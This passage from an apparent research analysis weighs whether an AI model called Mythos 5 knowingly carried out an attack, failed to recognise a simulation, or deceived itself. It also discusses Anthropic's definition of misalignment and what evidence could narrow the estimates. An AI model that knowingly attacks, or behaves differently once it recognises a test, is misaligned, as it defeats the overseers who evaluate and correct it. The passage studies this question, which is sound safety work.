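| 30 : 40 : 30 | Least favourable | 3% | 39% | 58% |

The probability that Mythos 5 knew ranges from 6% to 58% across the table's assumptions, so the evidence does not establish a knowing attack. The evidence does make "could not tell" less likely under every assumption. Much of that lost probability shifts to "misled itself", which is the most likely explanation in two of the four rows and as likely as "could not tell" in another.

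Anthropic's verdict of misalignment therefore depends partly on how it defines the term. It counts biased reasoning as misalignment even if the model didn't notice the bias. Under that definition, the last two columns both count, and the probability of misalignment is between 53% and 97%.

If the missing control showed that Mythos 5 is very good at recognising simulations, that would justify dividing "could not tell" by 10 in every row. The probability that the model could not tell would then be at most 15%, but the probability that it knew would still range from 9% to 58%. To narrow that range, investigators would need evidence that separates self-deception from pretence, such as a reliable way to read from the model's internal activity what it believed when it acted.
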